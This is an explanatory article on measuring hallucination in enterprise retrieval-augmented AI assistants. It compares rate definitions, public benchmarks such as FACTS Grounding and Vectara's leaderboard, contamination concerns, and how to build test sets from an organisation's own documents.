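# Measuring hallucination in enterprise AI systems: context-grounded tests, prompt variation and validity

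## What a hallucination test of a deployed system measures

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce fluent statements that have no basis. This is usually called hallucination. The term covers both getting a fact about the world wrong when answering from memory and stating something the documents do not contain when answering from documents. Organisations that run language models over their own contracts, manuals or personnel policies have to watch for both, but they can check most directly for statements missing from the documents. A hallucination test asks the system a set of questions, compares each answer with the source text, and reports how often the answers contain something the text does not support.

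### One question, from search to checking

Suppose an employee asks an assistant that answers from company policies how many unused holiday days carry over into next year. The assistant converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for stored passages with similar numbers. It finds five, including the carry-over section of the holiday policy. These passages are the context, the text the answer should be based on. Software then assembles the prompt, which is everything the model receives: standing instructions ("answer only from these passages, and say so if the answer is missing"), the five passages and the question. The model replies that five days carry over, that a manager must approve this, and that the days expire on 31 March.

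This design, in which the system searches for passages and then answers from them, is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Sun, Wei and Hsieh (2026), in *Corpus2Skill*, call it the dominant approach for customer support, compliance work and question answering inside companies. Its weakness, they write, is that the model receives only a handful of passages and has no way to check whether they include the best evidence. A bad answer can therefore come from the search or from the model, and a test that examines only the final text can't distinguish the two.

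To check the reply, someone splits it into claims, each a single checkable statement. This one has three: five days, manager's approval, expiry on 31 March. Suppose the retrieved passages give the number of days and the approval rule but no expiry date. The date is then an unsupported claim, one that the context contradicts or does not back. An answer is grounded only if every claim that needs support has it in the context, so a single stray date makes the whole reply ungrounded. (Inferences that a passage invites without quite stating them make the line harder to draw.)

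A strict grounding test checks whether the retrieved context supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. The days may really expire on 31 March under a payroll rule that the search failed to fetch, but the test would still flag the date as unsupported. Or the search may have fetched last year's policy, and the company has since cut the allowance to three days. The test would then pass "five days", although it is false, because the context fully supports it.

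Checking a reply against the supplied passages is more practical than checking it against the world. A checker can compare a reply with five passages in a few minutes, whereas checking it against the world requires a verified answer to every question. An employee can also trace a supported claim to its source. However, a company that tests only for grounding will not learn from the test that its policy store is out of date.

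### The parts of a test

Any such test fixes six things, and a change to any one of them can move the result.

| Part | What the tester decides |
|---|---|
| Questions | Which topics, how hard, and how many have no answer in the documents |
| Context | Whether to hand the model fixed passages or let the system search for its own |
| Prompt | The instructions and format around the question |
| Model settings | Which model version, how much randomness, how much reasoning effort |
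| Labelling rule | What counts as unsupported, and who or what decides |
| Summary figure | What to count, and what to divide it by |

A context-grounded test set consists of questions, their context and a way to decide whether the context supports a given answer. Many test sets include unanswerable probes, which are questions whose answer is absent from the context. The right response to these is to abstain, either by declining to answer or by reporting that the information is not available. The fabrication rate is the share of unanswerable probes to which the system gives a specific answer.

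A hallucination test that supplies fixed passages measures the model alone, whereas one that runs a live search measures the whole system. Sun and colleagues converted the first kind of test into the second using RAGBench, a public collection that pairs each question with its own passages. They pooled the documents within each subset, which produced pools of 221 to 12,727 documents, so the system had to find the evidence for each question among distractors.

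Settings are easier to overlook. Temperature, for example, controls how much randomness enters the choice of words. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, normally sets it to 0 for models that answer directly and 0.6 for models that reason at length first, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

The labelling rule probably affects the result most. Either human readers or a second model, called a judge, can apply it. Two numbers describe a judge's quality: its detection rate, the share of ungrounded answers it catches, and its false-alarm rate, the share of grounded answers it wrongly flags. The result also depends on what the judge is given. In Artificial Analysis's GDP.pdf test, which has 100 professional tasks over 4,592 pages of documents, the judge receives the task, the answer and one pass-or-fail criterion at a time, but never the documents. It can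 therefore miss an invented detail that no criterion covers. In Artificial Analysis's version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, the graders compare every piece of work with its source documents, and one material hallucination reduces the score for that task to zero. Both tests cover document work, but only the legal one checks the whole answer for unsupported claims.

### One set of answers, several rates

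Suppose the company asks its assistant 100 questions. The assistant declines 20 and answers the other 80. Those 80 answers contain 400 claims, and the checkers find 10 of them unsupported, each in a different answer.

| Unit | Calculation | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Per claim | 10 of 400 | 2.5% |
| Per answer | 10 of 80 | 12.5% |
| Per question | 10 of 100 | 10% |

All three figures are correct, and a supplier could report any of them as the "hallucination rate", but they respond differently to changes in the system. If the assistant added five supported claims to every answer, the rate per claim would halve to 1.25%, although staff would see as many errors as before. If it declined every question, the rate per question would fall to zero, but the assistant would be useless. If all ten unsupported claims were in one answer, the rate per claim would stay at 2.5% while the rate per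 answer fell to 1.25%. For an employee about to act on a reply, the rate per answer comes closest to the risk, though it counts a reply with one unsupported date the same as a reply with ten unsupported claims.

The hallucination rate also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose 25 of the 100 questions were unanswerable probes, and the assistant declined 20 and invented answers to the other five. Its fabrication rate on the probes is 20%, and those five inventions make up half of its ungrounded answers. Without the probes, the same assistant would give 5 ungrounded answers in 75, or 6.7%, compared with 12.5% on the full test. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless it is reported with its unit, the number of abstentions and the share of probes.

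### Three published definitions

Published studies are at least as messy as the invented example. Sun and colleagues used 200 expert-written questions to test several ways of searching 6,221 customer-support articles from Wix, a website-building company. A judge gave each answer a groundedness score from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of questions whose answer scored below 0.6. The judge separately scored how well each answer matched the expert's, a measure the researchers call factuality.

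| System | Hallucination rate (groundedness below 0.6) | Mean groundedness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense: one search by meaning, then answer | 0% | 0.889 | 0.537 |
| RAPTOR: one search over a tree of summaries | 0.5% | 0.909 | 0.704 |
| Agentic: the model runs repeated searches | 50% | 0.528 | 0.705 |
| Corpus2Skill: the model browses folders of summaries, then documents | 4.5% | 0.859 | 0.767 |

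The 0% rate here can include answers with unsupported claims. The mean groundedness was 0.889, so at least one answer scored below 0.9, and a cut-off of 0.9 would have given a rate above zero for the same answers. If the score is the share of an answer's claims that have support, an answer with two unsupported claims out of five scores exactly 0.6 and is not counted.

The comparison with factuality is more troubling for anyone choosing a system, because dense search had a perfect hallucination rate but matched the experts' answers least well. The agentic system failed the grounding test on half the questions, yet its answers were much closer to the experts'. Sun and colleagues attribute the near-zero rates of the single-search systems to their design, since a model given little text has little room to drift from it. If that text comes from the wrong article, the model can report it faithfully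 and still not help the customer. They add that systems that search repeatedly face a stricter check, because the judge flags any claim that the accumulated documents do not exactly support. The agentic system's 50% rate therefore reflects the measure as well as the system, and a buyer would want to see both the hallucination and factuality scores.

Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost (2025) count a much narrower kind of hallucination in *SEER*. They asked models to copy out the phrases in a transcript that express emotion. The hallucination rate is the share of returned phrases that do not appear word for word in the text, ignoring capitals and punctuation. On single sentences, the three worst models, all small, had rates of 12.3%, 15.2% and 16.3%.

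The rule needs no judge, which makes it attractive for an assistant that quotes policy clauses. But it counts a quotation with one harmless word changed as a hallucination, and it does not catch an exact quotation of the wrong passage. Wrong passages were common. In the longer texts, models marked phrases as emotional in up to half of the neutral sentences. These errors lowered the models' accuracy scores but did not affect their hallucination rates.

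AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, is further still from document work, and its figures are among those a buyer is likely to meet. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, set out the method. The model receives a hard factual question, in a field such as law, health or software, with no documents and no search tool. The instructions tell it to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A judge then marks the answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. With *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* for the number of questions in each group,

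accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The second fraction is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, so it measures guessing.

By that measure, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November 2026 at its highest effort setting, and GPT-6.2 Sol had 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). These are percentages of the questions each model did not get right, so neither figure means that the model is wrong more than half the time. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy of any model, 79%, and a net score of 67 on the results page for the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so Fable 5.2 answered about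 12% of the questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate is roughly 57%, because that 12% is divided by the 21% of questions it did not get right.

Low rates also need careful interpretation, because a model that knows little can still have a low rate if it declines to answer when it does not know. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. Declining is useful in a policy assistant, but it is not the same as giving the right answer.

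The figures also depend on the questions. Jackson and colleagues filtered theirs to keep them difficult for the leading models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, which cut the set from 6,000 questions to 3,000, partly by dropping ones that had become too easy. It warns that scores on the two versions are not comparable. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the older set. The difference between that 51% and November's 59% is not evidence that OpenAI's models got worse, because the two figures come from different versions of the test.

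AA-Omniscience provides no context for a claim to depart from. This is not a flaw in the benchmark, which Jackson and colleagues explicitly contrast with tests for contradictions against the input. A model that guesses freely on AA-Omniscience might also guess when a company's search returns nothing, but the company would have to test this by asking its own system unanswerable questions.

### Where the test comes from, and which prompts it uses

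Practitioners who agree on a definition and a unit still disagree about where the test material should come from. A shared public benchmark lets a buyer compare systems on equal terms. Questions about the organisation's own documents resemble the real work more closely, but someone has to write and label them. Synthetic documents are written for the test, so the tester knows in advance which facts they contain. Much of the disagreement is about validity, or whether a test measures what its users think it measures.

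The other choice is which prompts to test. Prompts for the same task can differ in wording, format and instructions, and these prompt variants can produce very different results. Sampath and colleagues asked the model LLaMA 3.3 70B to identify emotional phrases in the same sentences using two formats. It scored 0.43 out of 1 for overlap with the human annotators when it had to list the phrases, but 0.25 when it had to reproduce the sentence with the phrases marked, partly because any copying error earned a zero.

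Some testers run many variants of the prompt and report the ambiguity, the share of questions for which at least two variants produce different answers. Others test only the prompt that staff will actually use, because employees never encounter the other variants. This requires fewer runs and keeps the test close to the deployed system, but it leaves reliability, whether a repeat of the test would give the same result, partly unexamined. The result may depend on a phrase in the instructions that someone later rewrites.

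## The case for shared public benchmarks

The main argument for shared test material is that it saves work. FACTS Grounding, a public test from Google, has 1,719 requests, so testing fifteen models would produce about 25,800 answers. At five minutes per answer, one person would need about 2,150 hours to check them against their documents, which is more than a year of full-time work. A company would have to repeat part of that work whenever a supplier released a new model. Few buyers could justify this for one purchase, but if one organisation runs the test and publishes the results, all buyers can use them.

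A shared benchmark also tests every model under the same conditions. A supplier that runs its own test can pick the questions, instructions and unit that suit its model. In the invented example above, the choice of unit alone turned 2.5% into 12.5%. Most suppliers ranked on a shared benchmark have no say in those choices. If the maintainers keep part of the material secret, suppliers can't train their models on that part.

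### How FACTS Grounding works

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google test built from requests that outside contractors wrote by hand. Each example combines a document from the web, a request about it, and an instruction to answer only from that document. In one, the user asks for a summary of a study's findings on pregnancy outcomes in women over 40, across three kinds of complication. The requests call for long answers rather than a name or a number, so each answer contains many claims that could be wrong.

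Documents can be up to 32,000 tokens long (very roughly 24,000 words), tokens being the word fragments that models process. The mean is only about 2,500 tokens, so most of the test uses documents of a few pages. They come from five business fields: medicine (29%), law (22%), internet and technology (19%), finance (18%) and retail (11%). About 61% of the requests are to find facts, or to find and summarise them. Most of the others are to explain a term, compare concepts, analyse effects or list pros and cons. The researchers checked every example by hand and removed those that broke the rules, along with scanned documents with unreadable text.

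They then split the set into 860 public and 859 private examples. Anyone can read the public ones or run them on their own system. Google holds back the rest to stop developers from tuning their models to the test. The published score averages the results from the two halves.

FACTS Grounding grades each answer as a whole, so one unsupported claim fails it. Three judge models from different companies apply this rule, and the score is the average of their pass rates. However, each judge mislabelled between 13% and 20% of answers in a check against human labels.

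A model could do well under this rule by avoiding specifics. If asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it might give the grounded but useless answer that "the company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The judges therefore also decide whether each answer addresses the request, and an answer fails if all three agree that it does not. Requiring unanimity makes the filter lenient, and Jacovi and colleagues intended it to remove only the worst answers.

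| Model (December 2024) | Score before the filter | Score after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6% | 83.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| o1-preview | 62.1% | 61.7% |

Jacovi and colleagues put the reduction at 1% to 5%, although the average scores of the nine models they tested fell by only 0.4 to 2.9 points. The filter moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second, but that change means little because the top two models were less than a point apart with and without the filter, and each score had a margin of error of nearly two points. The filter probably matters more because it stops developers from raising a model's ranking by training it to be vague.

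### The scores, and a change of judges

In December 2025, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues published new results in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. They kept the same requests but replaced the three judges with two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and slightly changed the judges' instructions. They also added three other tests, of answering from memory, searching the web and answering questions about images. The headline "FACTS Score" is the average over all four tests.

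| Model (December 2025) | Grounding score | FACTS Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 50.4 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 68.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 51.3 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 53.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 50.5 |
| o3 | 36.2% | 52.0 |

About three in ten of GPT-5's answers contained an unsupported claim or evaded the request, and nearly two thirds of o3's did. The margin of error is about two points for most models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead is therefore probably real, but the next three models are too close to rank on this test.

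A company that wants an assistant for its documents should check the grounding score, because the overall score can be misleading. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first overall but fourth on grounding, where it tied with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI's o3 ranked fifth overall but 14th of 15 on grounding.

The best grounding score fell from 83.6% in December 2024 to 74.2% a year later, but models did not necessarily get worse. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects scores, lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3% on the benchmark, against 69.9% in the December 2025 table, and a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%, against 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since the requests did not change, most of the difference presumably comes from the new judges and their instructions. This difference is larger than the gap between most neighbouring models in the table. FACTS Grounding is therefore much more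 useful to a buyer for comparing models scored by the same judges than for estimating how often any of them hallucinates.

By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the grounding leaderboard with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since. Google DeepMind (2024) promised at launch to keep updating the leaderboard, but a buyer should still check a score's date and which judges produced it before relying on it.

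### Vectara's summarisation leaderboard

Vectara sells software for building RAG systems and has run a public hallucination leaderboard since 2023. The leaderboard tests models on a single task, summarising an article. A fixed prompt instructs the model to use only the article, infer nothing, and stay under 20% of the original length. Vectara's own detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), compares each summary with the article and scores it from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

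The prompt gives the model a set sentence to use if it can't summarise a text. Vectara leaves these refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports them separately, through an "answer rate". Its chart of the 25 best models includes only those that answered for at least 95% of the articles. This threshold still leaves some room for gaming, because the leading model hallucinated in 3.3% of its summaries, and a model that refused the hardest 5% of articles might avoid more errors than the leader made in total.

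SourcePulse's *hallucination-leaderboard by vectara* reports that the original version used 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories from the public CNN/Daily Mail corpus. This test eventually became too easy. A copy in Ecosyste.ms' *Hallucination Leaderboard* shows that the top models had hallucination rates between 0.6% and 1.1% on 12 August 2025. On 1,000 documents, that is the difference between 6 bad summaries and 11, too small to rank models with any confidence.

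Vectara replaced the articles in late 2025. The new set has 7,731 articles, up to 32,000 tokens long, in ten fields including law, medicine, finance and sport. Roughly half are easy, such as a first-person news article about panic attacks, and the rest are more complex, such as a passage from a chip manual explaining which pins determine how the device starts up.

Hallucination rates rose sharply on Vectara's new test. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro, then just released, was at 13.6%. Vectara also found higher rates on longer articles and complex ones. The new test separates the leading models again. A company with its own ageing test set would have to notice that it no longer separated the models, then fix it. But the old and new rates are not comparable,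 so nobody can use them to see whether models improved over that period.

### Documents the models have already read

Contamination means that a model's training data included some of the test material. The FACTS documents come from the web, so the training data of many models probably included some of them. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge this and give three reasons why the benchmark is still useful.

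One argument for the benchmark is that contractors wrote new requests for it. Even a model that had read a document had never seen the question about it, and people often do ask new questions about well-known documents. This argument was strong in December 2024 but is weaker now, because half of the requests have been public since then and the December 2025 version reused all of them. It applies in full only to the private half.

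Jacovi and colleagues also argue that reading a text during training does not teach a model to confine itself to that text. FACTS rewards a model for leaving out what it knows from elsewhere, even when that knowledge conflicts with the document. This seems right, but familiarity with a text can still raise or lower the score. A model that remembers a famous court ruling may state it correctly without reading the passage closely, or it may add a true detail from another source and fail. Neither is likely with an internal travel policy that no model has seen.

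Finally, they argue that all the leading models train on huge amounts of web text, so none has an unfair advantage. If the models' exposure is similar, this supports the ranking, but the scores themselves could still be inflated. If familiarity added five points to every score, the order would stay the same, but every score would overstate performance on a company's private documents.

The private half can help detect one kind of contamination, because a model that trained on the public requests should score noticeably higher on them than on the private ones. But a gap of six or seven points can arise without any leak, which limits the sensitivity of this comparison. At launch, when no model could have trained on the published requests, Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 77.5% on the public half and 70.9% on the private half. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 81.9% and 76.9%, while o1-mini did slightly better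 on the private half. The private half is also not completely secret, because testing a model over the internet means sending the requests to the company that runs it.

Vectara keeps its whole article set private so that developers can't download it and train on it. But the set includes news stories and chip manuals, which are often on the web, so models may well have been trained on them already.

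### What the requests leave out

The people who wrote the FACTS requests were told to avoid anything that needed expert knowledge, mathematics, logical reasoning, or a judgement about an author's tone or intent. Jacovi and colleagues then removed requests that still needed expertise, mathematics or complex reasoning. Even the requests about financial documents, which make up 18% of FACTS, should therefore not require the model to add two lines of a balance sheet. The exclusions probably make labelling easier, because a judge does not have to decide whether a figure missing from the document follows from figures in it. But office workers often ask questions that need such inferences. For example, an assistant has to do a calculation to tell an employee who starts in September their holiday allowance for the year.

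The writers had to produce requests that the document could answer, so the test can't measure how often a model fabricates answers to unanswerable ones. The model also receives the right document, so the test doesn't measure how well it can find that document itself.

The documents may also differ from a company's own in less obvious ways. The published examples include money-saving tips for college students and a comparison of economic systems, both seemingly written for a general reader. A company's files are more likely to contain unexplained abbreviations, clauses that refer to other contracts, and several versions of the same policy. Vectara's chip manual is closer to this, but models in that test only have to summarize it.

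Defenders of shared benchmarks can reply that a model that adds unsupported claims to answers about short, clear documents is unlikely to do better on difficult ones. If so, a low score is more useful to a buyer than a high one. For example, o3's score of 36.2% on short web documents, with no arithmetic involved, is a good reason to leave it off a shortlist, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% is a much weaker reason to trust it with supplier contracts.

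A company can also run the 860 examples in the public half through its own assistant, with its own instructions and settings, and compare the result with the plain model's. The comparison could show that new instructions had made grounding worse, though it would not show how the assistant handles the company's policies.

### Who runs the test

Both leaderboards belong to companies with a commercial interest in the results. When FACTS Grounding launched, Google's models took the top three places, and the Hackster article *Google's DeepMind Aims to Fix LLMs' Lying Ways* remarked that critics might wonder why. As safeguards, Google keeps half of the benchmark private, uses judges from more than one company, and has Kaggle, a data-science platform, run all the evaluations. However, Google owns Kaggle, so Kaggle is not an independent evaluator.

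The later results are more reassuring than the safeguards, because an OpenAI model led the grounding leaderboard in March 2026 and in December 2025 Google's newest model scored lower than its predecessor. The current judges come only from Google and OpenAI, which is a smaller concern. In the 2024 tests, models rated their own answers about 3% higher on average than those of other models. If the new judges do the same, averaging two judges' scores would give a favoured model an advantage of one to two points, much less than the 7.5-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* recommends caution about specific rankings and calls for replication by researchers with no ties to an AI company.

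Vectara's interest is more direct. It sells tools for reducing hallucinations, so it benefits when published rates are high, and it ends its announcement of the new leaderboard by offering readers its detector and its "Hallucination Corrector". This does not make the rates wrong, and Vectara also benefits from having a leaderboard that people trust. But outsiders can't check the rates properly, because the articles are secret and the detector is the commercial version of HHEM. SourcePulse notes that an open version is available, which a buyer could use to score summaries of other texts. The detector's accuracy is also in question. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) examines HHEM's weaknesses and proposes a different judge.

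### The same models on both leaderboards

If shared benchmarks measured a general tendency to hallucinate from documents, two good ones should rank models in roughly the same order. Four of the models Cheng and colleagues tested also appear in Vectara's launch results from the same period.

| Model | FACTS Grounding: answers that failed | Vectara: summaries with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30.4% | over 10% |
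| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.0% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.2% | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 45.3% | over 10% |

Gemini 3 Pro came fourth of 15 on FACTS Grounding but missed Vectara's top 25, partly because Vectara also tested many small models that are missing from the FACTS table. The contrast is clearer in the Gemini 2.5 family. Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate of any model that met Vectara's 95% threshold, but it scored 84.1% on the FACTS Grounding list from LLM Stats, nearly four points behind the preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

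The tasks are different enough to explain some of this. Only 3.8% of FACTS requests are for a plain summary, and Vectara's instruction to infer nothing is stricter than an instruction to use only the document. A short summary also contains fewer claims than a long answer, which may be one reason Vectara's rates are so much lower. FACTS also uses general-purpose models with written instructions as judges, whereas Vectara uses a specialised detector.

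Vectara points out the high hallucination rates of "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. The FACTS results support this only in part. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview came last in 2024, and o3 and o4-mini came last in 2025. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reason before answering, were among the best.

A buyer could investigate the disagreement fairly easily. Vectara has published its prompt, so anyone can have Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise the 860 public FACTS documents and then score both sets of summaries with the same judge. If Flash-Lite scored higher, the task would probably explain the reversal. If it scored lower, the likely causes would be Vectara's articles or its detector, and only Vectara could investigate those further.

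## The case for tests built from an organisation's own documents

A company that buys an AI assistant to answer questions about its policies wants to know how often the assistant will mislead its staff. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 74.2% on FACTS Grounding doesn't measure this, because the benchmark uses other people's documents and questions and counts a trivial error the same as a serious one. Those who favour custom tests think these differences have a large effect on the hallucination rate. If they are right, even a perfect public benchmark can only help the company choose a shortlist, and the company still has to test the shortlisted assistants on its own files.

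Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, although they draw a different conclusion from it. They built eight RAG systems by pairing two search methods with four models. They first tested the systems on 317 questions about the GDPR (the EU's data-protection law) and Luxembourg's civil code, taken from their earlier benchmark, *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026). They then tested six of the systems on 142 new questions about the same two laws, drafted by an outside legal expert. The table shows the share of answers about the civil code that contained an unsupported claim.

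| System | Benchmark questions | Expert's new questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, keyword search | 8.3% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4, search by meaning | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4, keyword search | 15.5% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5, search by meaning | 22.0% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, search by meaning | 32.1% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, keyword search | 45.8% | 40.8% |

Five of the six rates moved by less than six points, and Das and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's rankings hold for new questions. But if a law firm had picked the benchmark's winner, its system would have tied for fourth on the expert's questions, with four times the error rate. The documents were the same both times, so the change in questions must have caused the difference.

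However, the result depends on the measure. If only contradicted claims count, the same system's rate rises from 16.6% to 19.7%, and it has the lowest rate of the six on the expert's questions. The 16.6% is odd, because contradicted claims are supposed to be a subset of unsupported ones, so their rate can't exceed 8.3% unless the two measures compare the answers with different texts. The study shows that new questions can overturn a ranking, but not that they usually do.

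### From use case to test questions

Designing a test starts with writing down what the assistant is for and which mistakes would be serious. Martinon, Lorenzo de Brionne and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems*, did this for Alban, an assistant that helps an investment fund examine companies before a deal. They read its answers and listed the ways it failed. Replying in English to a French question only wastes time, but an invented or missing fact can distort an investment decision. For a policy assistant, a wrong deadline for claiming parental leave matters far more than a wrong room number. Serious errors are easy to miss in a low overall error rate unless they are reported separately.

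The questions should come from real use. The tester can take them from the assistant's logs if it is already running; otherwise, helpdesk tickets and emails are a fair substitute. The tester sorts the questions by topic and by who asks, removes personal details, and samples each group, taking extra questions from rare groups where errors would do serious harm. Spelling mistakes and vague wording should stay in, because the assistant will have to handle them.

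The rate of ungrounded answers can depend heavily on who is asking. On the civil-code benchmark, Llama with keyword search gave ungrounded answers to 26% of the questions typical of legal experts and 80% of those typical of ordinary citizens. With search by meaning, the rates were 36% and 23%. A test that used only the experts' questions would have favoured keyword search, the worse method for the public.

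Next, the tester saves a dated copy of the document store and runs every test against it. Otherwise an answer that was right in March may fail in June because someone changed the policy, and the assistant will seem to have got worse. Someone who knows the documents then marks the passages that support the right answer to each question. If two documents state the same rule, the item should list both, or the test will count finding the second one as a search error. *ESG-Bench* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from companies' sustainability reports, and its labellers also recorded whether the evidence was in text, a table or a graphic. That record is useful if an assistant reads paragraphs well but tables badly.

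Logs alone may contain too few of the hard cases, so the tester adds some:

- **Unanswerable probes.** The tester can take a real question and remove the document that answers it from the frozen copy, after checking that no other document does. Of the 300 test questions in ESG-Bench, 158 have no answer in the passage supplied. A small Llama model fabricated answers to 26 of them, a fabrication rate of 16.5%.
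- **False premises.** One benchmark question asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, when it requires no such thing.
- **Conflicting and outdated documents.** These are common in any store that keeps old versions.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford-led study of commercial legal research tools, reports some striking errors caused by the third kind. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave "undue burden" as the standard courts apply to abortion regulations, although the Supreme Court had overturned it and the articles the tool cited discussed the reversal. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI presented a rule on vehicle searches as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. A company's assistant would make the same kind of error if it quoted last year's expenses limit.

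### Labels and a held-back part

Before anyone labels an answer, the team needs a written guide to what counts as an error. The guide must cover even small matters, such as empty politeness, which Martinon and colleagues told labellers not to count as hallucination. Magesh and colleagues checked their guide by giving it to a new labeller who had not seen the earlier labels or discussed anything with the team. The new labeller agreed with the original labels on 85.4% of 48 responses. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77.

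Two experts should then label each answer independently and settle their disagreements afterwards. In ESG-Bench, a third annotator decided when the first two disagreed. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 across three groups of annotators, so the labels depended somewhat on which group assigned them. Martinon and colleagues had a second annotator review the first one's work and a third settle persistent disagreements. This is probably quicker, but a reviewer who can see the first label may be inclined to accept it.

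A trial run can help catch faulty items. In *VLAIR* (2025), a study of legal research tools by the benchmarking company Vals AI, two questions named the wrong jurisdiction, and nobody noticed until the testers had collected the answers. The testers re-ran one question but no longer had access to the products when someone flagged the other, so they dropped it, although three of the four products had detected the mistake.

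Finally, the team holds back part of the test and never uses it to adjust the assistant. The team should split the test by document rather than by question, because two questions about one policy can share an answer. In ESG-Bench, which splits by report, training on 2,807 examples raised a small Llama model's accuracy on the 300 held-back questions from 76% to 91%, but lowered the accuracy of Google's small Gemma model from 71% to 63%. A team that looked only at its training examples could easily have missed that drop.

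### A complete test item

The item below is invented and continues the holiday example. The employee's question is deliberately close to how people type.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | "got 8 days left, do they all carry over to next year?" |
| Context, passage A | Leave policy 2026, section 4.2: "Employees may carry over up to five unused days. The line manager must approve the request by 15 December." |
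| Context, passage B | Leave policy 2026, section 4.3: "Carried-over days expire on 31 March." |
| Context, passage C | Leave policy 2025, section 4.2, no longer in force: "Employees may carry over up to eight unused days." |
| Supporting passages | A for the limit and the approval, B for the expiry date |
| Acceptable answer | "No. You can carry over five of the eight if your manager approves by 15 December, and you must use them by 31 March." |
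| Minimum for a pass | Gives the five-day limit and adds nothing that A and B do not support |
| Failing answer | "Yes, all eight days carry over if your manager approves by 15 December." |
| Reason for failing | The eight-day limit comes from passage C, which is out of date |

A labeller who checked the failing answer against all three passages could pass it, because passage C supports it, so the item has to record which passages are in force. The labelling guide should also specify whether the assistant may add that the employee will lose three days. No passage states this, but it follows from the five-day limit.

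Other failures are harder to see, such as when the assistant gives the acceptable answer but adds that the company will pay for the other three days. No passage mentions payment, but a labeller in a hurry might pass the reply because everything else in it is right. The tester can check for this failure directly by asking "can I get paid for the other 3?", where the right response is that the policy does not mention payment for those days.

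Martinon and colleagues give a real example of a subtle failure. In an answer about 2019, Alban gave a company's average activity rate, a measure of how much of its consultants' time goes on client work, as 66.5%. The source it cited contained that exact number, but for 2017, so the labellers marked the sentence as unsupported.

### Finding out whether the search or the model failed

A tester can't tell from a failed item alone whether to repair the search or the model. Because each item lists its supporting passages, the tester can check by running every question twice, once with the passages the search retrieves and once with the correct passages supplied by hand.

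| With retrieved passages | With correct passages | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | No error |
| Fail | Pass | The search missed the right passage or added misleading ones |
| Fail | Fail | The model misread the text or added to it, or the item is faulty |
| Pass | Fail | Chance, or an incomplete list of supporting passages |

The second row covers two problems. In the holiday example, the search might return only the 2025 policy, or it might return both policies and the model might choose the wrong one. Software can distinguish these cases by checking whether the search retrieved passage A. If it did, removing old policies from the store is probably a better fix than a new search method. Answers also vary from run to run, so a single pair of runs is only a first indication.

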